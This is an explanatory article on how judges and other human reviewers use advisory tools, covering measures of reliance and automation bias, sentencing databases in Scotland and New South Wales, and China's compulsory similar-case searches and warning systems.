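# Do human reviewers consult advisory tools, and do they stay independent of them?

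## What is an advisory tool, and how can its influence be measured?

An advisory tool is a system that gives information or a suggestion to a person, here called the reviewer, who makes the final decision and is free to ignore the tool. Judges use such tools when they set bail or pass sentence, doctors when they read scans, and officials when they choose which claims to investigate. People who check the output of AI systems now get similar help.

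Policies that require a human to oversee an algorithm are based on the expectation that this person will catch its mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) disputed this, arguing that people given algorithmic advice tend to scrutinise the case less and typically override the advice in the wrong cases. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, found at most modest effects on judges' decisions and no sign that judges rely on the tools too much. These conclusions probably differ partly because researchers count different things as reliance, so the measures need explaining before the findings.

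### Four kinds of help

Advisory tools differ in how close they come to making the decision. A display of past cases only shows how similar cases ended. For example, a judge sentencing a burglar might enter the offence and the criminal record, and see that forty comparable offenders received between 12 and 30 months.

A risk score puts a number or category on the likelihood of some outcome. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that American judges see at bail hearings. It rates an arrested person's risk of missing a court date and of committing a new crime on six levels each, and adds a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A recommendation names a decision. In the same system, a fixed formula combines the scores with local considerations to recommend either "cash bail" or "signature bond",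 which means release without a deposit. A draft gives the reviewer the most, because it includes the reasons as well as the result. A language model writes the judgment, the discharge letter or the refusal of a benefit, and the reviewer edits and signs it.

These categories overlap. A display of past cases that highlights the median sentence is close to a recommendation, and so is a risk score in red type. Such differences in wording, order, labels and defaults are called framing when the information itself stays the same.

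Measuring an advisory tool's influence involves three separate questions: whether the reviewer opens the tool, whether the decision changes as a result, and whether the change is for the better. Log files can answer the first where consulting the tool is optional, and the question hardly arises where a clerk attaches the score to every file. Answering the second requires a comparison with the decision the reviewer would have made without the tool. Answering the third requires a standard of correctness, which courts often lack. Prison sentences, for example, can't be checked against a known correct answer. Even at bail hearings, where the legal question concerns something observable, the judge's decision determines which outcomes can be seen, because nobody learns what a person held in jail would have done if released.

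Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool can predict better than judges do without improving their decisions, and that even a very accurate recommendation has little effect if judges routinely disregard it.

### Agreement and influence

The easiest figure to collect is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer's decision matches the tool's advice, whatever the reason. A high agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean the tool has much influence. Suppose a reviewer agrees with the tool in 75 of 100 cases, but would have made the same decision in 72 of those cases without it. The tool's influence is then the difference, 3 cases in 100. The other 72 decisions match because the reviewer and the tool work from much the same facts, and because many cases are easy.

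Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, put this into a formal model. In it, each judge has a default decision for every case. Where the default already matches the recommendation, nothing changes; where the two differ, the judge gives way with some probability *J*, which they call responsiveness. If *a* is the share of cases in which the default matches, it follows that

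$$\text{agreement rate} = a + (1-a)\,J$$

For the invented reviewer, 0.75 = 0.72 + 0.28 × *J*, so *J* is about 0.11. This reviewer agrees with the tool 75 per cent of the time but gives way in only roughly one disagreement out of nine. The model leaves out reviewers who decide against advice they would otherwise have matched. If five decisions move towards the tool and two move away, agreement rises by three, although seven decisions have changed.

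In practice, the 72, which is the agreement there would have been without the advice, can't be observed directly, because a judge who has already seen a score can't reliably say what they would have decided without it. To estimate it, a researcher computes the tool's advice for every case and randomly assigns whether the reviewer sees it. The assignment is unrelated to the seriousness of a case, so the two groups of cases differ only by chance, apart from the advice. The agreement rate in the group where the reviewer doesn't see the advice is the estimate. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, for example, Ben-Michael and colleagues report counts that put agreement at 69.9 per cent without the recommendation and 75.5 per cent with it.

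Detecting a small effect requires a large trial. With 100 cases in each group, the standard error of the difference between 72 and 75 per cent is about 6 points, so a gap of 3 points could easily arise by chance. Reducing that error to 1 point takes nearly 4,000 cases in each group.

The obvious alternatives to random assignment are weaker. Comparing the same court before and after it adopts a tool also captures the effects of every other change in those years, such as a new statute or a new chief judge. Comparing judges who open the tool with judges who don't is worse, because the two groups probably differed to begin with. Where consulting the tool is optional, researchers can randomise which judges are offered access. Suppose 30 per cent of the judges with access open the tool, and decisions across that whole group shift by 3 points. The shift among those who opened it is then about 10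 points, as long as the offer itself had no effect on the rest.

Raji and Liu argue that even random assignment can mismeasure a tool's influence, because the design of a trial can change how judges respond to the tool. A judge who sees the score in only half of the cases may ignore it in all of them to treat defendants consistently. A tool that flags too many people as high risk may exceed the judge's capacity to respond, and one that makes visible errors may lose the judge's trust. In each case, the trial would poorly predict what happens once a court shows the score every time. Raji and Liu support this argument with a model and a simulation on data from an existing trial, which show that the distortion is possible but not how large it is.

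### How far a decision moves

Where the decision is a number, researchers can measure movement within a single case. The usual procedure has three steps: the reviewer states a first view, sees the advice, and gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the reviewer covers:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

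Suppose a judge first thinks of a 24-month sentence, the tool suggests 36 months, and the judge imposes 30. The weight of advice is (30 − 24) / (36 − 24) = 6/12 = 0.5, which means the judge moved halfway to the tool's figure. A value of 0 means the judge kept the original figure, and a value of 1 means the judge adopted the tool's.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the ratio can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first view. If the judge in the example had reacted against the tool and imposed 21 months, the weight would be −0.25. If the tool had suggested 25 months and the judge had settled on 27, the weight would be 3, even though the judge had moved by only three months. A mean weight of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because it can come from judges who all compromise or from a group in which half copy the tool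 and half ignore it.

For yes-or-no decisions, the nearest equivalent is the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the number of decisions people switched to agree with the system, divided by the number in which they initially disagreed with it. The measure excludes cases of initial agreement because they don't clearly show whether people relied on the system.

Measuring influence this way requires a record of the reviewer's view before they saw the advice, which courts mostly lack but laboratories have. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 of them recorded the participant's decision before showing the advice. Twenty of the 22 also used novices, mostly crowd workers or other lay people, so it is unknown how well their results transfer to experienced judges.

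Neither measure works for drafts. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe that people working with a language model often don't accept or reject its output at a clear point, and may keep one sentence while discarding the next. They suggest using edit distance (a count of the changes that separate one text from another) and measures of similarity in meaning. But edit distance, like agreement, can't show whether a reviewer who changed nothing weighed and approved every line or read none of them. Planted errors, which Ibrahim and colleagues also propose, measure influence better because the researcher knows which statements are false and can count how many remain in the signed version.

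### When following advice is right

Moving towards advice can improve a reviewer's estimate, and reviewers often move too little. Suppose that the reviewer's estimate and the tool's estimate are equally accurate and that their errors are independent. The average of the two then has half the error variance of either one alone, and the best weight of advice is 0.5. A reviewer who stays at 0 out of pride in independent judgment ignores useful information. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* gives the general rule that the weight should be *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the ratio of the precision the reviewer attributes to the advice to the precision they attribute to their own first estimate. Advice that seems twice as precise as the first estimate should get a weight of two-thirds, and advice that seems a third as precise should get a quarter.

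Yaniv (2012) finds that people who already hold an opinion become more accurate by consulting others, but tend to gain less than they could because they give their own opinion more weight than other people's. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) summarises the wider literature in the same way.

The argument for averaging applies only partly to courts, because a sentence is not an estimate of a hidden true number. Past sentences still show what other judges do, so a judge who wants to treat like cases alike has a reason to move towards them. But judges can see things that are missing from the tool's data, such as signs of remorse, and when these are important to a case, the judge has good reason to give the tool's figure less weight.

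So a measure of good use has to take account of whether the advice was right.

| | Reviewer follows the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance on one's own judgment |

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis adopt a stricter definition from earlier work, which requires the person to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. A reviewer who accepts everything from a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time meets the first definition in 90 per cent of cases, but doesn't meet the stricter one because they haven't distinguished correct advice from incorrect.

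Adding the reviewer's first view to the table exposes this. Relative AI reliance is how often the reviewer switched to the tool's answer when the reviewer began wrong and the tool was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the reviewer kept their own answer when they began right and the tool was wrong. A reviewer who switches in 12 of 20 cases of the first kind and keeps their answer in 7 of 10 of the second scores 0.6 for relative AI reliance and 0.7 for relative self-reliance. The person who accepts everything scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

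*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports data for the two-by-two table. In the study, 236 West Point cadets identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could revise their answer. The researchers randomised whether the suggestion was correct. The table uses only the algorithm's suggestions in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for 702 young, university-educated members of the public who had done the same task three years earlier.

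Kahn and colleagues cautiously attribute the gap to military education. At least part of it may have a simpler explanation: in the practice rounds the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, and people who know the answer need advice less. Participants who received no suggestion also had no chance to revise their answers, so it is unknown how many would have changed them on a second look anyway.

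### Telling anchoring from learning

Anchoring is the pull of a judgment towards a figure seen beforehand, even when the figure carries no relevant information. The judge who went from 24 months to 30 may have learned something from the tool or may only have anchored on 36, and the weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases. Experiments on anchoring separate the two by using figures that have no bearing on the case, such as a throw of dice. If judges who throw a 36 then impose 28 months on average and judges who throw a 12 impose 23, nothing about the defendant explains the five-month difference.

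The judges must know that the number is random, because if they are misled into believing that it comes from a well-tested tool, it is sensible for them to move towards it.

Deliberately wrong advice tests whether reviewers check a tool's output. Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* defines it similarly, as overreliance on algorithmic advice despite warning signals from other sources. A reviewer who follows a normally reliable tool into an error that no one could have spotted is unlucky rather than biased, which is why Kahn and colleagues left out the rounds in which an important feature of the aircraft was hidden. The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats the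 two as competing tendencies that both degrade decisions.

The share of wrong advice in an experiment affects the result. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. An experiment with many planted mistakes may therefore make participants more careful and understate how often reviewers would miss a rare mistake at work.

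Selective adherence means following advice when it fits what the reviewer already believes and ignoring it otherwise. An overall average can hide this. If an official accepts warnings about one ethnic group 60 per cent of the time and identical warnings about another group of the same size 20 per cent of the time, the average is a moderate 40 per cent. Researchers detect selective adherence by keeping the advice the same and changing the person it concerns.

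Steering is a systematic shift of decisions in the direction the tool favours, whether or not the reviewer notices. A tool can have influence without steering. If it turns ten releases into detentions and ten detentions into releases, it changes the outcome for twenty people but leaves the detention rate the same. Steering can also occur when no reviewer makes a mistake. A display of past cases from an unusually harsh decade would lengthen sentences even if every judge gave it a sensible weight. To detect this, a researcher can randomly give some judges that display and others one from a milder decade, then compare the average sentence in the two groups.

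## Do judges look at past sentences when consulting them is optional?

Courts in Scotland, Canada and the Australian state of New South Wales gave judges optional systems that displayed past cases. The Scottish system fell into neglect, but the one in New South Wales was still running in 2023, 33 years after its launch.

### From the case to the range

Lawyers call such a database a sentencing information system. The judge selects the offence and adds features of the crime and the offender, such as a weapon or an earlier conviction. The system then shows the spread of sentences in matching earlier cases.

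*Assessing Methodological Approaches to Sentencing Data & Analysis Report 2* (Gormley, O'Malley and colleagues, 2022), a review for the Irish judiciary, describes the Scottish version. A team from the University of Strathclyde developed it with senior judges between 1993 and the mid-2000s for the High Court of Justiciary, Scotland's highest criminal trial court. Judges could change the search criteria and see how the pattern of sentences changed. They could also see appeal outcomes and read the sentencing judge's notes on anything important that the standard categories missed. The researchers took the first cases from court archives, and judges' clerks later entered new ones on a template. The database grew to about 15,000 cases from 15 years.

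Filtering quickly shrinks even a pool of 15,000 cases. If a judge filters by five yes-or-no features, and each one halves the pool, about 470 cases remain. After ten, about 15 remain, which is too few to show a reliable spread of sentences. So the judge has to choose between many loosely similar cases and a few closely similar ones.

### An alternative to guidelines

A sentencing information system shows judges the range of past sentences. Judges don't have to explain a sentence outside that range, whereas they typically have to justify going outside the range in a binding guideline. Scottish judges were encouraged to check whether the sentence they had in mind was broadly in line with similar cases, but the system never named a correct sentence, and they could still pass whatever sentence they thought appropriate.

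The senior judges who started the database also had a political reason to prefer it. According to Gormley and colleagues, government ministers were proposing intrusive guidelines at the time, and the judges saw the database as a way to pursue consistency without such guidelines.

The judges' support for the system is therefore weak evidence that they would use it, because a database can help to prevent legislation even if no one consults it.

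### Checking a sentence already in mind

The Scottish approach assumed that judges would decide on a sentence first and then compare it with the range. The order matters for independence, because a judge who sees the range first may simply pick a point in it. The assumption is plausible, since experienced judges probably form a view while reading the file. But the system's sponsors only encouraged this order, so judges could have looked at the range first. Asking them which they did wouldn't settle the matter, because a judge who values independence would be more willing to admit to checking a sentence against the range than to copying one from it.

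### Why one system lasted

The Canadian criminologist Anthony Doob built sentencing databases for several provinces in the 1980s. In 1990 he warned that information alone was unlikely to make sentencing consistent if judges were free to ignore it and no formal authority backed it. Gormley and colleagues think Scotland's experience confirms this.

In their account, the system had no core funding and no institution of its own. It depended on the senior judges who had championed it, and the new head of the appeal court didn't support it in the same way. The threat of intrusive guidelines also seemed to have receded. The university handed the system over to the court service, which declined to introduce the recommended training and quality checks. Clerks then saw no need to enter new cases. As the data aged, judges consulted the system less, which presumably gave the clerks even less reason to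 update it. Two of the authors, Jay Gormley and Cyrus Tata, worked at Strathclyde, whose researchers had built the system, so the account may understate the possibility that judges didn't find it very useful.

Ireland built a similar system, inspired by the Scottish one, and opened its data to the public. That system also stopped, reportedly for lack of money.

New South Wales launched its Sentencing Information System in 1990 and expanded it in 1996 into the Judicial Information Research System, which also holds legislation, judgments and manuals for judges. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Annual Report 2022–23* (2023) lists 1,392,543 page hits for the year, below the target of 1.5 million. Hits had declined in the preceding years, and the report's breakdown by user shows which users accounted for the decline.

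| Page hits by user group | 2018–19 | 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, magistrates and their staff | 602,000 | 606,000 | +1% |
| Government agencies, including prosecutors and legal aid | 702,000 | 451,000 | −36% |
| Professional associations and other subscribers | 358,000 | 336,000 | −6% |
| Total | 1,662,000 | 1,393,000 | −16% |

Use by the courts hardly changed over the five years, staying between about 573,000 and 614,000 hits a year, including during the pandemic. But hits from the Supreme Court fell by 22 per cent, while those from the District Court rose by 19 per cent.

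However, most of these hits have nothing to do with past sentences. The sentencing statistics received 165,814 hits in 2022–23, about 12 per cent of the total and 15 per cent fewer than four years earlier. The Commission doesn't split that figure by user. If judges, magistrates and their staff made up the same share of these hits as of all hits, they opened about 72,000 pages of statistics in the year. That is about four pages a week for each of the 350 judicial officers the Commission counted in 2012. Even if lawyers never looked at the statistics, it would be only about nine. A single search can take several pages, so the number of cases in which anyone looked is probably smaller.

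The Commission cautions that usage is only one measure of the system's value and that feedback may be a more reliable one. It quotes a retiring Supreme Court judge who credited the system and the state's other electronic resources with making the job possible. It also prints a message from a barrister who wrote during a trial, with the database open in a browser tab. However, the Commission chose these compliments for its own annual report, and neither mentions the sentencing statistics.

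This system survived partly because it has a permanent owner, the Commission, which the law requires to help courts achieve consistency in sentencing. The Commission spent 2.6 million Australian dollars on legal information in 2022–23, and its staff load new sentencing data within one to four months of receiving them. Judges also have other reasons to log in, because the system includes legislation and suggested jury directions that they need. Lawyers have access too, whereas the Scottish judiciary kept its data to itself. A judge in Sydney who never opens the statistics may therefore still hear about them from a prosecutor.

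These differences occurred together, so a comparison of so few systems can't show which one mattered most. Judges in New South Wales are free to ignore the statistics, as they were in Scotland, yet the system there has lasted. This suggests a narrower version of Doob's warning, that maintaining the database may need formal authority. Chinese courts later went further and made searching for similar cases compulsory in some circumstances.

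### Who decides which cases are similar

A graph of past sentences depends on someone's choices about which facts to record, which of them a judge can search by, and what to count as the sentence. Each choice can change the range of sentences the judge sees, even though the graph may look like a plain record of what courts do.

The Scottish researchers concluded that they couldn't use the data that public agencies already held. Official Scottish statistics still make it hard to connect a sentence with the offender's plea. A display built on them would mix people who received a reduction for pleading guilty with people convicted after a trial, so a judge sentencing someone after a trial would see a range that was too low. The team therefore created its own categories, and the judges made the main decisions about which cases would count as similar. That probably made the system more useful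 to them, but it also meant that the display reflected their own view of what matters in a case, and the range would not account for anything they all overlooked.

When an offender has several convictions, most databases file the case under one principal conviction. Often an administrative body chooses the principal conviction instead of the court, and the choice may be fairly arbitrary when two offences are about equally serious. The database must then record either the sentence for that offence alone or the total sentence for all the offences.

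In ten invented robbery cases, six offenders committed only a robbery and received 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 years. The other four also committed an assault. They received 4, 4, 5 and 5 years for the robbery, and 6, 7, 7 and 8 years in total.

| What the display shows | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery-only cases | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| All ten cases, sentence for the robbery | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
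| All ten cases, total sentence filed under robbery | 3 years | 4.5 years | 8 years |

The figures in all three displays are true, but a judge who has six years in mind for a single robbery would find that this is longer than every earlier sentence in the first two displays and well within the range in the third.

Recording only the robbery sentence isn't always possible, because a Scottish court can impose one sentence for all the offences together. The Scottish system therefore let judges search by the "whole offence", which treats related crimes as a single course of conduct, as well as by the principal conviction. Gormley and colleagues consider the "whole offence" closer to how judges think about such cases. This approach also requires someone to decide where one course of conduct ends and the next begins.

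Sentencing statistics in New South Wales show the outcome for the principal offence, according to *Use and Limitations of Sentencing Statistics* (Potas, 2004). Potas argues that every case is unique and that no set of statistics can reliably dictate the sentence in any one case, so judges should treat the figures as one source of information among many. The system that provides the statistics also keeps the decisions of the state's Court of Criminal Appeal, so users can see when that court has quashed or changed a sentence. A judge can click through from a graph to details of the cases behind it, including the judgment if there was an appeal. The written reasons may explain why a sentence at the top of the range was so high. But readily available reasons come disproportionately from appeals, which tend to be unusual cases.

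The categories also change over time. LSJ's *New sentencing statistics now available on the Judicial Information Research System*, an article for the state's lawyers, describes an update that followed an overhaul of criminal penalties in September 2018. The statistics now include the new penalties, and users can filter for domestic violence. A judge sentencing a man for assaulting his partner can use the filter to exclude fights between strangers, which changes the range the judge sees even though the past sentences are the same.

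Errors and gaps in the data also matter. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *2009–10 Annual Report* called the reliability, accuracy and timeliness of the sentencing data the Commission received from the courts a significant challenge. The Commission still can't audit all of the data, so it makes targeted checks on data from the higher courts. Getting better information from judges is difficult too. Between 2011 and 2015, the Sentencing Council for England and Wales asked Crown Court judges to fill in a survey form for every sentence they passed. The completion rate was around 60 per cent, and the Council ended the survey partly because judges found it onerous. If judges skipped the form most often in complicated cases, a display based on it would have made sentencing look simpler than it was.

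If the display leads judges to move unusual sentences towards the middle of the range, those sentences enter the database and make the next range narrower. Later judges would then see more agreement than their colleagues had reached independently.

### What log-ins leave out

A log-in shows that someone opened the system, but not which range appeared on the screen or whether the sentence changed. In New South Wales, that person may have been a judge's assistant, because assistants have their own accounts and do research for judges.

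Total log-ins can also hide a trend. Suppose ten judges log in 60 times in the first month, 20 times in each of the next four and 10 times in each of the last three. The average is about 21 log-ins a month, but use was much higher in the first month and has since fallen to one log-in per judge per month. The judges may have lost interest, or they may have had fewer occasions to use the system, perhaps because they heard more civil cases, which involve no sentencing. Log-ins per sentence passed would show which explanation is right.

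The display may still influence judges who consult it less often. The judges in this invented example may have learned the usual range for common offences in the first month and no longer needed to look it up. The display would then have kept affecting their sentences, but the log wouldn't show it. A judge could also log in before every sentencing without ever changing the sentence they had planned.

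The system's effect is particularly hard to assess from counts when judges use it to check a sentence they already have in mind. Suppose judges check 100 intended sentences and leave alone the 80 that fall within the range. Of the 20 outside it, they change ten by a year each, five upwards and five downwards. Ninety sentences are unchanged, and so is the average, so there is no steering towards harsher or more lenient sentences overall. Yet the system has moved some outliers towards the range, as its sponsors wanted. To detect this, a researcher would have to give randomly chosen judges access and compare how widely sentences for similar cases vary in the two groups, because comparing averages would not show the effect.

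Judges can also change the search criteria after seeing the results. A judge who intends to impose six years and finds that similar cases received three to five can add or drop filters until six falls inside the range. The judge may reasonably be looking for a better comparison, or may be looking for support for the intended sentence. The log would show one visit in either case, and more recent log-in data on judges' use of generative AI in Pakistan has the same limitation. A record of each search and of the sentence the judge had in mind at the start would help distinguish the two.

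## What changes when judges must search for similar cases?

In China, the court's own rules require judges to search for similar past decisions before they decide certain kinds of case. Scottish judges, by contrast, could stop consulting the database whenever they liked. China's requirement still leaves open who does the search, whether it changes the decision, and why a judge would follow the results.

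The duty to search for similar cases began on 31 July 2020. For decades, court rules prohibited Chinese judges from citing earlier decisions in their judgments. In 2010 the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, created a category called Guiding Cases, which it selects and edits itself. A lower court that finds a Guiding Case with similar facts and legal issues must "consult and follow" it. But there were only 229 Guiding Cases by May 2024, so most disputes have no match. The search duty extended the pool to millions of ordinary judgments.

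### How a compulsory search works

The Supreme People's Court's 2020 opinions require judges to search for similar cases in four situations: when the case is going to the adjudication committee (a body of senior judges within the court), when a court president or head of division is supervising it, when the law on the point is missing or inconsistent, and when a search seems necessary for any other reason. In the first two situations, someone senior will already be looking at the case.

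The opinions also rank the cases by authority.

| Rank | Past cases | Effect of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guiding Cases | The judge must consult and follow it |
| 2 | Other judgments of the Supreme People's Court, and "typical cases" it publishes | The judge may refer to it |
| 3 | Judgments and reference cases of the province's high court | The judge may refer to it |
| 4 | Judgments of the next court up and of the judge's own court | The judge may refer to it |

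A Chinese judge who finds a match at one rank doesn't have to search the ranks below. Outside the Guiding Cases, judgments from the past three years take priority. So the judge may end up with a single judgment from a higher court, which is closer to a recommendation than a range like the one in New South Wales.

The judge then puts the results in an internal report for the other judges on the panel and any committee that discusses the case. The report is kept in a part of the file that the parties can't see.

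Judges may do little of the searching themselves. Yuan's *How "Case Law" Works in the Chinese Courts* describes internships at three Chinese courts between 2018 and 2022. The judge's assistant usually did the search, and an assistant who had an intern gave it to the intern first. The resulting list typically copied the reasoning of the earlier cases without explaining how they applied. So a file can show that a search took place even if the judge read only what a law student had selected.

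Yuan also saw judges and assistants at the Supreme People's Court searching for similar cases in 2018, before they were required to, so some of the searching after 2020 would have happened without the rule. One assistant cited a decision that went against her proposed ruling and rebutted it point by point, which shows that a search can lead to more reasoning as well as less.

### Software that sends cases and warnings

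The Supreme People's Court has told lower courts to develop software that "pushes" similar cases to judges. The software picks out the features of a new case, matches them against a database and automatically shows the judge the results. In 2017, the president of Shanghai's high court called his court's system "a necessary assistant for the judge". Yuan, an intern, tried it a few times and found that it often returned too few cases or poorly matched ones, and that it ran only on certain computers on the court's internal network. One intern's experience is weak evidence about a whole city's judges, but it comes from a user, whereas the praise came from the head of the court that had commissioned the system.

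Some software also warns about departures from past cases, and the clearest descriptions are of warnings to judges' superiors. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) uses the courts' own reports to examine two platforms, one in Jiangxi province and one in the city of Yibin. Both scan newly registered cases and flag sensitive ones to court leaders, including cases that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one. In Yibin, the leader must choose a response from a list, and the system records any failure to respond. The leader can follow the case's progress, send the judge relevant past decisions, or refer the case to a meeting. The platforms flag cases based on what they are about, and nothing in Papagianneas's account shows them comparing draft judgments with past outcomes.

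Other systems may do that. Southeast University's *The Achievements of Big Data Base in Law School have been Voted* (2018) announced an award for an "early warning system" for inconsistent decisions in like cases. The university had helped develop the system and said many courts in Jiangsu province were using it. 上海高院's *上海“数字法院”（二期）－数助监督子系统建设项目采购需求*, a tender from Shanghai's high court, describes warning points built into judges' case-handling software, with uniform application of the law among the aims. But *从经验理性到数字理性* (2024), by 肖, 及 and 牛 of a Shanghai district court, lists a system of warnings about deviating judgments among improvements to China's push platforms, so such warnings were probably not yet standard.

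It is unclear whether a warning about a draft goes to the judge, a superior or both. A warning that only the judge sees gives the judge a chance to catch an oversight. If a superior also sees the warning, even a judge who is confident in the draft has a reason to change it.

### What 10,000 judgments show

A study published in November 2025 collected 10,105 judgments that mentioned Guiding Cases or similar-case search, most of them from 2019 to 2021. Removing irrelevant references and combining linked judgments left 806 cases on Guiding Cases and 2,883 on similar-case search.

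Litigants cited a Guiding Case in 622 of the 806 cases. The rules require courts to respond, but they didn't in 524 of those 622. They responded in the other 98 and followed the cited case in 24. Courts also cited a Guiding Case on their own initiative in 173 cases, so most of the real use came from judges who had found one helpful.

Courts discussed similar-case searches in their judgments even less. In 85 per cent of the 2,883 cases, the court appeared to ignore a litigant's request for a search or the similar cases the litigant had submitted. The rules don't require an answer here, and one court pointed out that silence in a judgment doesn't prove that no search took place. The sample also includes only judgments containing the phrase "similar-case search", usually because a litigant had used it. The 85 per cent therefore measures how often courts gave no public answer, which may be very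 different from how often they didn't search. Even the judgments that acknowledged a search almost never identified the cases it had found.

The study found no decision that an appeal court had overturned expressly for failing to follow a Guiding Case. Its findings contradict a common claim in English-language scholarship that Guiding Cases are binding in practice because judges who ignore them risk being overturned on appeal. Of the 524 cases in which courts did not respond to a citation, 355 were themselves appeals. In a couple of cases, an appeal court did order a new trial because the lower court hadn't responded to a citation. Appeal courts also sometimes sent cases back because the judge had not searched for similar cases, and they used stricter language when they did. Judges therefore seem to risk more by skipping the search than by disagreeing with its result.

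The Guiding Cases also did not work as general principles. The most cited one concerns an elderly pedestrian with osteoporosis who was hit by a car. The insurer had to pay in full, even though her bone condition had contributed 25 per cent to her injuries. Later courts mostly applied this rule only to traffic accidents. Some reduced compensation by as much as 80 or 90 per cent where the victim had a serious illness, reasoning that illness differs from ordinary ageing. Judges who reason like this are hardly copying the search result, although a judge can also use a small factual difference to avoid an inconvenient case.

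Some Chinese judges also use past cases to establish facts, though scholars have tended to assume that such cases help only with questions of law. One judge searched for the usual daily compensation for a lorry that was out of use, to save the parties the cost of proving it. Others looked up how many claims a consumer had already brought, to decide whether the person was a genuine customer or someone who buys defective goods to claim damages. When one litigant objected that this invaded her privacy, the appeal court answered that the lower court was simply doing its job.

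The database behind these findings was incomplete, with the highest estimate putting its coverage at 70 per cent, and a keyword search can't detect influence that a judge doesn't mention. Other researchers, using linguistic tools, found that judges rely on Guiding Cases without citing them many times more often than they cite them. An experiment can detect this uncited influence.

### An experiment with one case from another province

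Before judges had to search for similar cases, Chen and Li tested whether a single decision from a "sister court", which has no authority over them, would change how judges read a vague rule (*The Foundations of Judicial Diffusion in China*, 2018). They sent a survey to judges at 19 courts in ten regions in July and August 2015, and 407 of the 488 surveys came back complete.

Every judge read about a woman who had lived with her boyfriend for three months, was often beaten by him, and stabbed him to death in his sleep. They also read a rule that a "long-term" victim of domestic abuse who kills the abuser "may" receive a lighter sentence. Chen and Li told 203 randomly chosen judges that a court in Henan province had recently been lenient in a similar case, in which the couple had lived together for two months. All the judges then said whether the leniency rule applied and what sentence they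 would impose.

| | Told of the Henan case | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Judges assigned | 203 | 204 |
| Rule applies | 161 | 145 |
| Rule doesn't apply | 32 | 51 |
| No answer | 10 | 8 |
| Share of answers saying that the rule applies | 83.4% | 74.0% |

The difference is 9.4 percentage points (p = 0.026), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 18 points, so the effect could be small or substantial. In the comparison group, 26 per cent of judges thought that the rule didn't apply, so a 9.4-point shift means that about 36 per cent of such judges changed their view, provided that no one changed in the other direction.

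Sentences didn't differ detectably between the groups (p = 0.622). Chen and Li suggest that judges accepted the Henan court's reading of "long-term" but weren't sympathetic enough to the defendant to be lenient, which the rule permits but doesn't require. The experiment was also small enough that it could easily have missed an effect. In both groups, judges who thought that the rule applied gave shorter sentences. If this view takes three years off a sentence and an extra 9.4 per cent of judges hold it, the average sentence falls by less than three and a half months. With about 200 judges in each group and sentences that typically vary by three years around the average, the standard error of the difference is about the same size.

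The judges filled in the survey anonymously and returned it in sealed envelopes, and the Henan court couldn't overrule any of them. So a past case can influence judges even when no superior is watching. Chen and Li also gave the task to law students, whose response didn't detectably differ from the judges'. This suggests that the influence didn't depend on judicial training or working conditions. But judges who hadn't passed the bar examination didn't respond to the case. One judge whom the researchers contacted afterwards attributed this to a firm belief that past cases shouldn't be used to interpret a statute.

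The set-up is more like having cases pushed to judges than like searching for them, because someone else chose the one case each judge saw. A harsh decision might have moved the judges the other way, but Chen and Li didn't test this.

### Consistency or supervision?

Compulsory search might make outcomes in similar cases more consistent simply by showing judges what their colleagues have done. In *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, a study of the limits of sentencing discretion, 吴 (2021) analysed nearly 50,000 criminal judgments from Beijing and found that the judge's identity explained between 5 and 11 per cent of the variation in sentences for five common offences. Most judges stayed close to the collective pattern, while a small minority departed from it significantly. If that holds elsewhere, compulsory search would mainly help by influencing those few judges.

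The other possibility is that judges follow past cases because it is safer than reasoning afresh. The policy's official purpose already includes supervision. According to China Justice Observer's *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (2019), the Supreme People's Court promoted consistency between cases to ensure effective supervision of trials. Shanghai's courts also built the supervision part of their digital system first. A second tender, 上海高院's *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*, describes a first stage from 2023 devoted to supervision and warnings, followed by tools to help judges handle cases.

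Court leaders used to approve judgments before they took effect. Reforms from 2015 took that power away and gave judges lifelong responsibility for the quality of their decisions. Leaders then worried about losing control of sensitive cases, and the flagging platforms were partly a response to that worry. Leaders can no longer change a ruling themselves, but they can ask a judge to reconsider it or send the case to a meeting whose advice isn't binding.

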